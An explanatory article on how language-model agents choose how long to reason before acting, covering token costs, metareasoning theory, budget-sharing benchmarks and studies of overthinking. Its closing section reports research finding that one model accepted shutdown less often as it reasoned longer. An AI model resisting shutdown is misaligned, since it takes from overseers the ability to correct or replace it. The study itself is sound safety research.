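# How Language-Model Agents Decide How Long to Think Before Acting

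## Thinking and acting in a language-model agent

A language-model agent is a computer program in which a large language model uses tools to carry out a task. The model searches files, runs commands or edits records, reads the results, and picks the next action. Most current models can also write out reasoning before they act. This reasoning often improves the action, but it takes time, costs money and changes what the agent does afterwards, so someone or something has to decide how much of it the model writes.

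*PORA* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on choosing thinking time step by step, uses a calendar task to illustrate the problem. An agent has to update an entry, but its records conflict. For example, an email and a booking page might give different times for the same meeting. If the agent thinks briefly, it writes the wrong time and needs two repairs. Thinking at length lets it resolve the conflict and write the right time on the first try, but uses part of a budget that later steps also need. The long thinking helps when plenty of budget is left but can hurt when little is, and nobody knows whether it helped or hurt until the task ends.

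### Tokens and the reasoning trace

Language models work on tokens, short pieces of text such as words, parts of words and punctuation marks. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an account of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, Bolin (2026) explains that software turns the prompt into a list of integers, each pointing to an item in the model's vocabulary. The model then produces new tokens one after another, and the software turns those back into text. Providers charge by the token, and several times more for a token the model writes than for one it reads.

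A reasoning model works through a task step by step in writing before it answers. This text is called the reasoning trace, and its tokens are called thinking tokens. *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) credits OpenAI's o1 with making such models popular in 2024, and warns against taking the word "reasoning" to mean that they reason like people. Users rarely see the whole trace. According to *Thinking*, a page in Anthropic's Claude documentation, customers receive at most a summary, and on many models nothing by default, though they pay for every thinking token. Writing the trace is one use of test-time compute, which is all the computation spent running a trained model rather than training it.

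Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that pass their input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. That number is the same for hard and easy questions, so a problem with many dependent steps may not fit into a single pass. Writing more text helps because the model reads its own tokens back on the next pass and continues from there. Anthropic's documentation gives the example of finding the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The model divides 1071 by 462, leaving a remainder of 147, then 462 by 147, leaving 21, then 147 by 21, leaving 0, so the answer is 21. Each division after the first needs the remainder from the one before it.

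In complexity theory, nearly all known results place transformers without a written chain of steps inside TC⁰, a class of problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve, according to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026). With a long enough chain, transformers reach classes that researchers believe to be much larger, including PTIME, the problems a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows polynomially with input size. With no limit on the chain, they can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general computer. In the proofs, the written tokens record the simulated machine's state and the contents of its tape, and the transformer works through the machine's steps in order. Experiments in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) are consistent with these results, since written steps improved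 the performance of transformers with few layers.

A model can add steps by writing text or by repeating computation inside the network without putting it into words. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) covers both approaches.

These theorems concern what a transformer with the right weights could compute. They don't show that training finds those weights, or that a thousand extra tokens will be useful. In the calendar case, the long trace helps if the agent uses it to compare the two records, but not if the agent only restates the request.

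### The agent loop

An agent runs the model in a loop. A program called the harness assembles a prompt from its instructions, a list of tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a tool call or a final message for the user. If it returns a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. The loop ends when the model returns a final message. The calendar agent would read the email, think, open the booking page, think again, write the entry and read the calendar's output. The full sequence of reasoning, actions and observations on one task is called a trajectory.

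The survey *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026) describes a loop with two more stages. The agent retrieves relevant memory before it proposes an action, and a checker validates the proposal before anything runs. Xu also ties the amount of deliberation to what an action can damage. A read-only query can go ahead with little thought, whereas a payment or a write may call for more evidence or a person's approval. The calendar entry is a write, and if its time is wrong, someone may act on it before the agent corrects it.

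The loop can be short or very long. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected about 4,300 sessions of everyday work with two coding agents, Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, from 43 developers. On average, a request led to 8.8 model calls and 10.8 tool calls. The median request needed two tool calls, but the top one percent needed 113 or more. Since a model can think at every call, the choice of how long to think may come up a hundred times within one request.

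### The cost of re-reading the history

Agentic coding uses roughly a thousand times as many tokens as a single-turn chat, a figure that *ACEM* (2026), a cost model for software agents, repeats from earlier measurements. Most of these are input tokens, because the model keeps nothing from one call to the next and the harness has to resend the whole history each time. If each step adds *a* tokens, the model reads 10*a* tokens on the tenth call and *a* × *N*(*N* + 1)/2 tokens over *N* calls. At 1,800 tokens a step, close to the averages in Zhu and colleagues' data, it reads 99,000 tokens over ten calls and about nine million over a hundred.

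Providers soften this with caching: they store the work already done on the unchanged beginning of a prompt and sell it back at a discount. Park, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses*, write the cost of one call as

*C* = *p*ᵣ*R* + *p*𝓌*W* + *p*ᵤ*U* + *p*ₒ*O*

where *R* is the number of tokens read from the cache, *W* the number of new input tokens written to it, *U* the number of new input tokens left out of it, *O* the number of output tokens, and each *p* the price per token of that type. Caching spares the provider most of the repeated computation, and Bolin describes the work of running the model as linear rather than quadratic when the cache holds. The customer's bill is another matter. Every cached token still carries a small charge at every call, and Park and colleagues found that cost often grew with the square of the number of tool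 calls.

The median token counts in Zhu and colleagues' data, at the prices they list for Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.8, give an idea of the proportions in one step:

| Part of the step | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-reading the history from the cache | 119,000 | $0.50 | 6.0 cents |
| Reading new material and caching it | 875 | $6.25 | 0.5 cents |
| Writing thoughts, tool calls and messages | 214 | $25.00 | 0.5 cents |

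Over all the sessions, the split was less lopsided, with 59.5% of the money spent on re-reading, 29.2% on new input and 11.2% on output. Cached history expires, often while a person is reading or typing, and the provider then processes it again at a much higher price. In the longest sessions that Park and colleagues examined, re-reading reached 73% of the cost. Thinking is only part of the output, making up about 41% of the tokens the models wrote in the Codex sessions. The Claude logs don't count it separately.

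Most current Claude models also keep earlier thinking in the conversation history, and Anthropic bills it again as input. This adds up slowly, since at the prices Park and colleagues list for the newer Claude Opus 5.5, writing a token costs as much as re-reading it from the cache a hundred times. But an extra call is expensive when the model has to re-read a long history. With 100,000 tokens of history, the re-reading alone costs as much as writing 1,000 tokens of thinking.

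So the cost of a thought depends heavily on how many later calls it saves or causes. Some of Yan and colleagues' experiments allow either 128 or 1,024 thinking tokens at a step. If the calendar agent had that choice and used its full allowance, the long thought would use 896 more tokens than the short one. At Opus 5.5 prices, the two repairs would cost more than those extra tokens once the history passed about 45,000 tokens, even ignoring anything the repairs themselves add. Early in a task, when the history is short, the repairs would be cheaper, at least in money.

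Thinking longer can save money but take more time than repairing mistakes afterward. In Zhu and colleagues' data, Claude models wrote a median of about 47 tokens a second, so 896 more tokens take about 19 seconds. The median step took about five seconds to generate and a fraction of a second to run its tools, so two repairs take around ten seconds. These speeds come from coding work and are only a rough guide to calendar tasks.

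A budget that counts only thinking tokens doesn't count re-reading. The same experiments give the agent 8,192 thinking tokens for up to twenty steps. If every thought uses its full allowance, that is enough for six long thoughts and fourteen short ones. A seventh long thought would leave too few tokens for the rest, even if it seemed sensible at the time. The model's context window, the maximum number of tokens it can handle in one call, sets another limit. When a Codex conversation grows past a threshold, the harness replaces the history with a shorter substitute.

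### Longer thinking, more attempts, search and checking

An agent can use test-time compute in ways other than lengthening its reasoning trace, and these methods fail in different ways. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) classify them in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* by how many attempts are open at once.

A model that thinks longer sequentially works on a single attempt, which it extends, revises or ends. This approach is simple to implement but vulnerable to early mistakes. If the calendar agent starts by assuming that the email is right, it can recover only by correcting itself later in the same trace.

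Sampling avoids that dependence. The system runs several complete attempts and then picks one by a vote or a score, so a bad start spoils only one attempt. This is harder for an agent because its attempts change the world. Five tries at the calendar need five copies of it, and Yan and colleagues note that not every environment can be restored and split in this way. Search also makes several attempts, but it compares them before they finish, drops the unpromising ones, and uses the computation on the rest.

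Checking means judging work that already exists. The check may be done by an ordinary program or a second model. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes using a second model to score recorded runs so that attempts can be ranked. The calendar agent could read its entry back and compare it with both records. Sampling and search depend on this kind of check, and a flawed one does more damage as the number of attempts grows, because more wrong answers can pass.

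*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) found problems with two ways of giving agents more computation. When agents had to keep extending a single trajectory, accuracy generally rose at first and then levelled off or fell. When they sampled several trajectories, at least one was correct more often, but the agents frequently failed to pick it. Because the two methods fail differently, saying only that an agent received "more computation" is too vague.

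### Who sets the amount

Developers first influence how long an agent thinks when they train its model. The training recipe published with DeepSeek-R1, as Raschka describes it, rewards a correct final answer in the right format and ignores the content of the reasoning trace. Models trained this way learned to write out steps, backtrack and correct themselves, without anyone prescribing how long the trace should be.

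The user can then choose an effort setting, a named level or number that sets how thoroughly the model works, and can add a token budget as a hard limit. A controller, the part of a system that decides how much thinking comes next, can change the amount during the task. It might let the calendar agent think longer when two records disagree and only briefly when the agent just has to confirm a date. Within these limits, the model usually decides how much to think. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* describes Claude as judging on each request whether to think and how much. In Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic doesn't let users turn thinking off.

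All of these can apply to the same step, but the cost of re-reading limits how freely they can be combined. Switching models mid-task makes the cached history useless, and changing the effort setting can too, although some Claude models allow a change for a single message that keeps the cache intact. At Opus 5.5 prices, uncached input costs twenty times as much as cached input, so a controller that switches often may spend more on re-reading than it saves on thinking.

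This leaves three questions. The first is when more thinking is worthwhile. Researchers treat this as the value of computation, which is the expected improvement in the final decision from one more piece of thinking, minus the time and compute it uses. The second is how systems decide how long to think, given that the calendar agent has to choose before it knows whether the short thought would have led to a mistake. The third is how this decision affects safety. An agent that thinks longer may catch a harmful error before it acts, and it leaves more text for an overseer to read, but it also has more opportunity to work out a plan that its users never wanted.

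## What one more computation is worth

A computation is worth only as much as it improves the action an agent then takes. This idea predates language models. In *Selecting Computations* (2012), Hay, Russell and colleagues trace it to 1968, when Matheson noted that a decision-maker can select computations by how much they are expected to improve the decision. I. J. Good independently proposed controlling chess search in the same way. In *Principles of metareasoning* (1991), Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed the idea into a theory of rational metareasoning, or reasoning about which reasoning to do.

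### The value of a computation

An agent starts with beliefs *b* about how good each possible action would be. If it stops thinking, it takes the action with the highest expected utility, where utility is a number for how good an outcome is. A computation *c*, such as comparing two records, changes the beliefs to *b*′, and the best action may change with them. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, write the value of computation as

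VOC(*c*, *b*) = E[ maxₐ E[*U*(*a*) | *b*′] − maxₐ E[*U*(*a*) | *b*] ] − cost(*c*)

The terms with *b* and *b*′ are the expected utility of the best action before and after the computation, respectively. The outer E averages over everything the computation might reveal. The agent keeps running the computation with the highest value until no computation has a positive value, and then acts.

Suppose the calendar agent can either ask the user which time is right (action A) or write the time from the email (action B). Asking always works but bothers the user, so it scores 0.6. Writing the time scores 1 if the email is right and 0 if it is wrong, with equal chances. Without more thought the agent asks, because 0.6 beats B's average of 0.5. Now suppose one more thought would reveal whether the email is right. Half the time the agent would learn that it is right and write the time, scoring 1, and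 the other half it would ask, scoring 0.6. That averages 0.8, compared with 0.6 for asking right away, so the thought is worth 0.2 minus a penalty for the computation it uses.

The value of a thought depends on how close the options are. If A yields *a*, between 0.5 and 1, the same thought is worth (1 − *a*)/2 before subtracting the value of the resources it uses. That is 0.25 when the options are equal and 0.025 when A yields 0.95. *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3* (Liu, 1999), which summarizes part of a book by Russell and Wefald, lists two cases in which computation is pointless: the resources it uses are worth more than its benefit, or it can't make a difference.

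Real reasoning is also fallible. If the verdict on the email is right with probability *q*, acting on it gains (*q* − 0.6)/2. At 80% reliability the gain is 0.1, and below 60% it is a loss. An agent that knew its reliability was that low would ignore the verdict and ask the user. An agent that trusts a verdict no better than a coin flip loses 0.05 on average, before counting the cost of tokens. So when an agent overrates its own reasoning, extra thinking can make results worse as well as more expensive.

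### Thoughts that pay off only together

Suppose that B yields 1 only if two independent conditions hold, each with even odds. For example, the email might have to be the newer record and concern the same meeting. B's average payoff is then 0.25. If the agent checks one condition and it holds, the average rises to 0.5, which is still below the 0.6 from asking the user. If the condition fails, B is worth nothing. The agent asks the user either way, so the check has no value even if it takes no time, and an agent that judges one thought at a time stops thinking at this point.

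A plan with two checks can still be worthwhile. If the first check succeeds, the second reveals B's payoff, and that information is worth 0.2, as before. The first check succeeds half the time, so the plan gains 0.1 on average. The agent always runs the first check and half the time runs the second, for an average of 1.5 checks. If each check reduces the agent's net payoff by *c*, the plan is worth 0.1 − 1.5*c*, which is positive when *c* is less than about 0.067.

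The formula above misses this because it values a computation as if the agent would act immediately afterwards. *Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) instead defines the value by assuming that the agent runs the computation and then continues in the best possible way, counting both the benefit of the whole sequence and the computation it uses. Hay and colleagues proved that whenever the one-step rule recommends another computation, the best policy also continues, so the rule's only possible mistake about stopping is to stop too soon. Callaway and colleagues add that the rule is optimal when each computation improves the decision less than the one before.

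In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989), Russell and Wefald call the one-step assumption "untenable in general". They used it anyway in a program for the board game Othello, and the program soundly beat a standard search method while examining significantly fewer positions.

To do better, the agent can treat its own thinking as a sequence of decisions. Hay and colleagues call this a metalevel decision problem. Its states are the results of the computations so far. In each state the agent can run another computation, at cost *c*, or stop and receive the expected utility of the best action given those results. The best policy maximises

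E[ maxᵢ *μ*ᵢ − *cN* ]

where *μ*ᵢ is the expected utility of action *i* when the agent stops and *N* is the number of computations it ran.

For small problems, one can solve this by working backwards. In the two-condition example, stopping after a successful first check is worth 0.6, while checking the other condition is worth 0.8 − *c* on average. After a failed check, the agent stops with 0.6. Starting with a check is therefore worth −*c* + ½(0.8 − *c*) + ½(0.6), or 0.7 − 1.5*c*. Acting at once is worth 0.6, so the difference is the 0.1 − 1.5*c* found above.

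Hay and colleagues also proved that an ideal agent's expected number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. Perfect information is worth 0.1 in the example, so if each check has a cost of 0.02, the limit is five. The best plan uses 1.5 checks on average. The limit applies only to the average. In one of their cases, the agent runs simulations that each double or halve the odds in favour of an option. Two opposite results cancel out and return the agent to its starting odds. If simulating was worthwhile at those odds before, it is worthwhile again, regardless of how many simulations the agent has already run. In such cases, any fixed cap on thinking will occasionally stop the agent too soon.

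Stopping too soon can still be much better than always thinking for as long as allowed. Callaway and colleagues compared policies that run at most 24 simulations before choosing among two to five options of unknown quality. Averaged over a range of penalties per simulation, the ideal policy scored 0.66, the one-step rule 0.60, and a policy that always thought for as long as possible 0.20. This last policy did about as well as the better ones only when the penalty was close to zero.

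### The cost of deciding how to think

Choosing how long to think also takes thought. *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (Thorstad, 2022) illustrates this regress with a decision about retirement savings. A person can choose an amount, choose a method for choosing the amount, think about which method to use, and so on without end. If every level takes time and effort, it is unclear which problem a rational agent should solve.

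Some theorists reply that the ever-larger problems converge on a limit that includes every way of deliberating, and that a rational agent takes the best option there. Others look for a level beyond which more deliberation always leads to the same action. Thorstad objects that people with limited minds don't face such endless hierarchies. He adds that each further level soon takes much more effort and brings less benefit, which is a practical reason to stop after one or two.

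Russell and Devika Subramanian's 1995 theory of bounded optimality offers another solution. It evaluates a whole program instead of each thought. The best program is the one that performs best on average on a given machine in a given environment, taking into account the time it spends thinking. An essay on Edge gives the example of a pedestrian in the path of a car. Deciding to pull them out of the way is of little use if it takes more than a few seconds. The designer chooses the program in advance, so the agent doesn't have to work out its own thinking policy during the task. The designer still has to search for the best program, and may not find it.

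Callaway and colleagues tested whether this still works when the time the agent spends choosing computations is counted. In their test, an emergency manager has 24 hours to decide which of 10 or 30 cities to evacuate before a tornado, using weather simulations that take between 15 minutes and 16 hours each. A policy trained in advance picks the next city to simulate in one to three milliseconds. It led to better decisions than spreading the simulations evenly, even when the researchers counted each choice as taking 3.6 seconds. They didn't count training, which makes sense only if the manager uses the policy many times.

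People may also rely on signals that take little effort to compute. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (Oh and Gobet, 2025) describes a model of memory in which people use the feeling of knowing something to decide whether to keep searching for it. For a language-model agent, a controller that uses a few tokens can save more computation than it uses, while a long written debate about whether to think can easily use more than it saves. Some newer agents use learned controllers to make this choice at every step.

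### Training a model on the value of computation

Training offers a way to build the policy into the model itself. De Sabbata and colleagues did this in 2024 with small models that had no previous training in long reasoning. For a question *x* with the correct answer *y*, they gave a reasoning trace *z* the reward

*R* = log *π*(*y* | *z*, *x*) − log *π*(*y* | *x*) − *γl*(*z*)

*π*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model gives the correct answer immediately, and *π*(*y* | *z*, *x*) is the probability that it does so after writing the trace. *l*(*z*) is the number of tokens in the trace, and *γ*, set to 0.1 in the paper, is the penalty per token. The reward is high when a short trace makes the correct answer much more likely.

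The model wrote four traces for each training question. The questions covered science, common sense, arithmetic and logic. The researchers kept the traces that scored above the average for their question, trained the original model on them, and repeated the process for five rounds. They compared this method with STaR, an earlier one that trains on traces leading to the correct answer, whatever their length.

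On Llama 3.2 3B, the new reward raised accuracy from STaR's 47.4% to 50.1% and cut the average output from 223 tokens to 171. On Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy rose from 61.9% to 63.5% and the average output fell from 215 tokens to 146. The evidence that the models learned when to think is weaker. The smaller model wrote 50% less on questions it could already answer without reasoning than on the others, compared with 34% less under STaR. For the larger model, the reduction was about 36% under both methods, so the reward shortened its outputs without making their length depend more on difficulty.

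One reason may be how the researchers selected traces. They compared each trace only with the other three for the same question, and log *π*(*y* | *x*) is the same for all four, so it cancels. The selection favours traces that reach the answer with little computation, but it doesn't test whether the model could have skipped the trace altogether, unless one of the four is empty.

De Sabbata and colleagues didn't test agents, and they note that doing so would require adding a penalty for tool use to the reward. The reward would also need a penalty for re-reading the history.

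### Sharing a budget among problems

So far, the penalty for a computation has been a given number. When several problems share a token budget, the penalty for using a token on one problem is whatever it could have achieved on another. A useful tool here is the performance profile, which comes from research on anytime algorithms by Shlomo Zilberstein and others. These algorithms can stop at any moment and return their best answer so far, and the profile shows how good that answer tends to be after each amount of time.

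Let *p*ᵢ(*t*ᵢ) be the chance of solving problem *i* with *t*ᵢ tokens. The aim is to maximise the sum of these chances while the tokens add up to no more than the budget. If the next token would add more to one problem than the last token added to another, moving a token between them improves the total. At the best split no such move is left, so the last token adds the same amount, *λ*, to every problem that receives any:

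*p*ᵢ′(*t*ᵢ) = *λ*

A problem gets no tokens if even the first would add less than *λ*, the minimum gain that justifies using a token. This threshold rises as the token budget shrinks.

The rule often favours a problem of middling difficulty, because easy ones are soon solved and very hard ones barely respond. But it assumes that returns diminish. When progress comes in lumps, the agent has to compare whole blocks of tokens, just as it had to consider both checks together in the earlier example. Here are some made-up chances of success for an agent that has already done some work on three problems:

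| Problem | Now | After 1,000 more tokens | After 4,000 more tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 97% | 98% |
| Medium | 40% | 70% | 80% |
| Hard | 2% | 5% | 85% |

With 1,000 tokens left, the agent should use them on the medium problem, for a gain of 30 percentage points. With 4,000 left and only these block sizes available, it should use them all on the hard problem, for a gain of 83 points. An agent that always chose the best use of the next 1,000 tokens would start with the medium problem and miss this larger gain.

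### Whether current models do this

An agent doesn't have such a table and has to guess from its progress. *R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, August 2026) tested how well models do this. It gave each model sets of six problems, with one budget shared across each set. Mathematics, competitive programming and abstract reasoning had 50 sets each, and every set had three easy problems, two medium and one hard, in random order. Difficulty was defined by how much three reference models wrote without a limit.

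Without tools, the budget was a number of output tokens. With tools, it was a number of actions that performed computation, such as running code. The researchers set it at 20% or 80% of what the same model used on a set when it had no limit. They also ran every problem separately, five times at each of five budget levels, and calculated which way of dividing the shared budget would have solved the most problems. The table shows each model's average score out of six, followed by the score for that best division:

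| Model | No tools, 20% | No tools, 80% | Tools, 20% | Tools, 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2.0 / 3.7 | 3.3 / 4.8 | 3.8 / 5.1 | 4.2 / 5.4 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 2.6 / 3.6 | 3.9 / 5.0 | 4.0 / 4.4 | 4.8 / 5.3 |
| GLM-5.2 | 1.4 / 2.8 | 2.0 / 3.3 | 3.4 / 4.3 | 4.1 / 5.1 |
| Hy-3 | 1.7 / 2.9 | 3.3 / 4.2 | 1.3 / 3.2 | 1.2 / 4.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.6 / 1.5 | 2.2 / 2.9 | 2.5 / 4.0 | 4.6 / 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.1 / 3.1 | 3.1 / 4.2 | 3.5 / 4.0 | 4.8 / 5.1 |

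The best division beat the model in 71 of the 72 combinations of model, subject, budget and tool access, and tied in the other. Without tools, it won by an average of 1.16 problems out of six.

These gaps overstate what a better policy could achieve. The best division relies on success rates that no agent knows beforehand, and because each level had only five runs, it also partly reflects luck. Wang and colleagues also compared the models with an equal split of the larger token budget. The equal split did better for three of the six models according to their abstract, and for four according to their results section. But they used a generous standard for the equal split, counting a problem as solved if any of 25 separate runs had succeeded within a sixth of the budget.

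The order effect is harder to explain away, because the order had nothing to do with difficulty. Without tools, every model was less accurate on the last problem in the set than on the first, at both budgets. With the tight budget, models spent between 21% and 53% of their output on the first problem, when an equal share would be 17%. They seem to have worked through the problems in order without saving enough tokens for the later ones. The best division of tokens always gave easy problems more than an equal share, because the first tokens often help most there when the budget is tight.

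Models with tools missed some problems that the best division of the budget would have solved. With the tight budget, most models had spent their actions on other problems. With the looser one, most gave up after partial progress on a problem they had solved when they worked on that problem alone. Four of the models substantially changed strategy in 39% to 63% of their runs, while Hy-3 and GPT-5.5 never did.

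Some of the tests are weak evidence about thinking time. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 ran with thinking turned off, and at the tight setting GPT-5.5 had only 36 tokens for six abstract-reasoning problems. Claude Opus 4.8 had a single action for six mathematics problems, the only combination where it matched the best division.

Wang and colleagues then tried a fix on three models with the tight action budget. The agent had to attempt every problem once before taking a second action on any of them. In programming, this raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score from 2.6 to 4.1 problems, GLM-5.2's from 2.0 to 2.9 and Hy-3's from 1.0 to 1.6. Results in the other subjects were mixed, and Hy-3 fell from 1.2 to 0.5 in abstract reasoning. The researchers attribute the gains in programming to feedback from compiling and testing code, which helps an agent judge where more work will be useful. The action budgets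 may also explain why programming differed from the other subjects. These models had seven or eight actions in programming, enough to try all six problems, but only two or three in the other subjects, where the rule therefore kept them from working on any problem twice.

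## How accuracy changes as a model thinks longer

In the made-up table of three problems above, the chance of success always rises as the agent spends more tokens. With real models answering single questions without tools, accuracy usually rises with more thinking at first and then levels off, and on some questions it falls.

### Matching the method to the difficulty

In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) measured how much one model could gain from extra test-time compute. They tested Google's PaLM 2-S* on 500 high-school competition problems from the MATH dataset. They sampled 2,048 answers to each problem and sorted the problems into five difficulty groups by how often the model was right. Their baseline sampled several answers and kept the one that a separately trained scoring model rated highest.

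They compared this with two other methods, one in which the model revised its own earlier answers in sequence and one in which the scoring model rated each step to guide a search. Revision worked best on easy questions, where the first attempt is often nearly right, while harder ones needed a mix of revisions and fresh attempts. Search helped on the third and fourth groups, but no method helped much on the hardest. On the two easiest groups, search became less accurate as the budget grew, apparently because it found wrong solutions that scored well.

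Choosing the best mix of revisions and fresh attempts for each difficulty group beat the baseline with as little as a quarter of the computation, for example 64 samples instead of 256. That figure leaves out the 2,048 samples used to measure difficulty. Later systems, such as the one in *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization* (Zhai, Li and colleagues, 2026), instead predict a suitable budget from features of the question that take little computation to obtain.

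Snell and colleagues also compared the model with one about 14 times larger that used no extra test-time compute. They gave both the same total computation, including training. Under standard estimates, a model *M* times smaller can then multiply its test-time compute by

*M* + 3(*M* − 1)/*R*

where *R* is the number of tokens the model writes while in use, divided by the number it was trained on. For *M* = 14, the multiplier is about 258 when *R* is 0.16, but only about 16 when *R* is 22. The smaller model generally won on easy and medium questions, or when *R* was low. The larger one tended to win on hard questions and when *R* was high, as it is for a heavily used product.

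Newer small models have done even better. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) found that a model with one billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, could beat one with 405 billion on MATH questions. The best method depended on the model and the scorer as well as the difficulty of the question.

### Forcing a model to stop or continue

PaLM 2-S* needed special training before it could revise its answers usefully. Reasoning models revise their answers within a single trace, so researchers can study how accuracy depends on the trace's length. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 questions and reasoning traces. To shorten the model's thinking, they inserted the marker that ends the trace, forcing it to answer. To lengthen it, they blocked that marker and added "Wait". In one example, the model counted two r's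 in "raspberry", then recounted after "Wait" and found three.

On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, adding "Wait" raised accuracy from 50% to 57%, or two more problems. The gain levelled off by the sixth "Wait", and blocking the end-of-thinking marker too often could send the model into repetitive loops. A re-analysis, *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025), found that most of the rise in the curve of accuracy against thinking length came from cutting the thinking short. Adding "Wait" had inconsistent effects: accuracy rose on the fourth and fell on the fifth. The curve therefore mainly shows that interrupting a model hurts accuracy, and is weaker evidence on whether thinking past its normal stopping point helps.

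Newer models reason at length without being prompted to, and their training can change how much accuracy improves as they think longer. *Budget Internalization* (2026) found that training with a fixed token budget improves accuracy within that budget but reduces the gains from thinking longer. Adding "Wait" made such a model write more but did not restore those gains.

### Repeated answers and abandoned ideas

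Early reasoning models often kept working after they had found the answer. *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) examines QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1. When asked for 2 plus 3, QwQ wrote 13 solutions in 901 tokens, although the first gave the right answer in 39. Across three sets of mathematics problems, when a response contained a correct answer, the first solution was correct more than 92% of the time. The first solution generally took up less than 60% of the response's tokens. The models also wrote more solutions for easy problems than for hard ones. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 4.6 solutions on the two easiest levels of MATH and 3.9 on the two hardest.

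A second solution can still be worth writing, because the first may be wrong. But much of this text was unnecessary. When Chen and colleagues trained QwQ on its own responses with the redundant solutions removed, it wrote 48.6% fewer tokens on MATH questions and stayed about as accurate.

On hard problems, the same two models often dropped good ideas too early. In *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that wrong responses used 225% more tokens than right ones and switched approach far more often. Over 70% of the wrong responses contained at least one approach that could have led to the right answer, according to grading models that were right about 82% of the time in a check.

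To test whether the switching caused errors, the researchers made words such as "alternatively" less likely during the first 600 tokens of each approach. On AIME 2024, this raised QwQ's accuracy from 38.3% to 44.1%. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy rose only from 73.8% to 74.8%.

### When longer thinking lowers accuracy

In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) used "Wait" to keep three small models (1.5 to 8 billion parameters) thinking well past their normal stopping points on three sets of mathematics questions. Accuracy rose and then fell for every model on every set. In one case, it rose from 82.2% with an average of 385 thinking tokens to 87.3% with 1,100, then fell to 70.3% with 15,980.

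Their explanation is that longer thinking makes a model's answers more varied. In a simplified version, the answers follow a bell curve with variance *σ*ₐ², and the reward follows another with variance *σ*ᵣ². If the centres are a distance *d* apart, the expected reward is

E[*r*] = exp(−*d*² / 2(*σ*ₐ² + *σ*ᵣ²)) / √(2π(*σ*ₐ² + *σ*ᵣ²))

This is highest when *σ*ₐ² + *σ*ᵣ² = *d*². If the typical answer is far from the target, more variety helps up to that point and then hurts. If *d* is smaller than *σ*ᵣ, more variety only hurts.

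The researchers found that one model's answers became more varied as they added "Wait". That fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since a model confused by repeated interruptions would also give more varied answers. The bell curve also gives credit for near misses, which most mathematics questions don't. The practical finding has stronger support. At 16,000 tokens, splitting the budget among independent attempts and taking a majority vote achieved up to 22% higher accuracy than one long trace.

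Thinking longer can also make larger models less accurate. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on tasks designed to make long thinking fail. In the counting tasks, the model reads about two items, such as an apple and an orange, along with irrelevant statistics or computer code, and must say how many fruits there are. The answer is always two. In the other tasks, the model predicts students' grades from their habits or solves logic puzzles by filling in a grid.

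The researchers varied length in two ways. They either requested a certain amount of thinking, or sampled five responses to each question without mentioning length and ranked them from shortest to longest. The table shows what happened as the thinking got longer, for three of the models:

| Task | Researchers requested more thinking | Model chose the length |
|---|---|---|
| Counting, with irrelevant numbers | Claude Opus 4 fell from nearly 100% to 85–90%; o3 was stable | Opus 4 fell similarly; DeepSeek-R1 fell from 70% to 30% with five distractions; o3 fell slightly |
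| Counting, with irrelevant code | Opus 4 fell from nearly 100% to about 80%; o3 improved; R1 barely changed | Opus 4 fell less; R1 was stable; o3 was mixed |
| Predicting grades, without examples | Opus 4 and R1 got worse; o3 had no clear trend | Opus 4 and o3 had no clear trend; R1 improved somewhat |
| Logic puzzles | Opus 4 rose, fell and recovered; o3 was mostly unclear; R1 fell | All three fell, R1 the most |

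The traces show some of what went wrong. In the counting tasks, models considered the simple answer and then went back to the irrelevant details. When the researchers worded a trivial question like a famous paradox, models recognised the paradox and tried to apply its complicated solution. o3 did better when added distractions made the paradox harder to recognise.

In the grades task, hours studied was the best predictor of a student's grade. When Opus 4 thought longer, it relied less on hours studied and more on sleep and stress. Giving the model examples of other students and their grades largely fixed this. On standard arithmetic tests, accuracy stayed high with longer thinking, so the failures depend on the kind of question.

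Longer reasoning can also make models worse at recognising questions that can't be answered from the information given. In *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026), models recognised such questions 77.1% of the time when they answered directly, but 62.1% when instructed to reason the longest. The instructions made almost no difference on similar questions that did have an answer.

### Expressed self-preservation

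Gema and colleagues also tested models on 15 sets of safety questions. One set covers their attitudes to being shut down, for example to make way for a better assistant. As Claude Sonnet 4 thought longer, the share of answers in which it accepted shutdown fell from 60% to 47%. The share rose from 72% to 76% for o3 and stayed at 71–72% for DeepSeek-R1.

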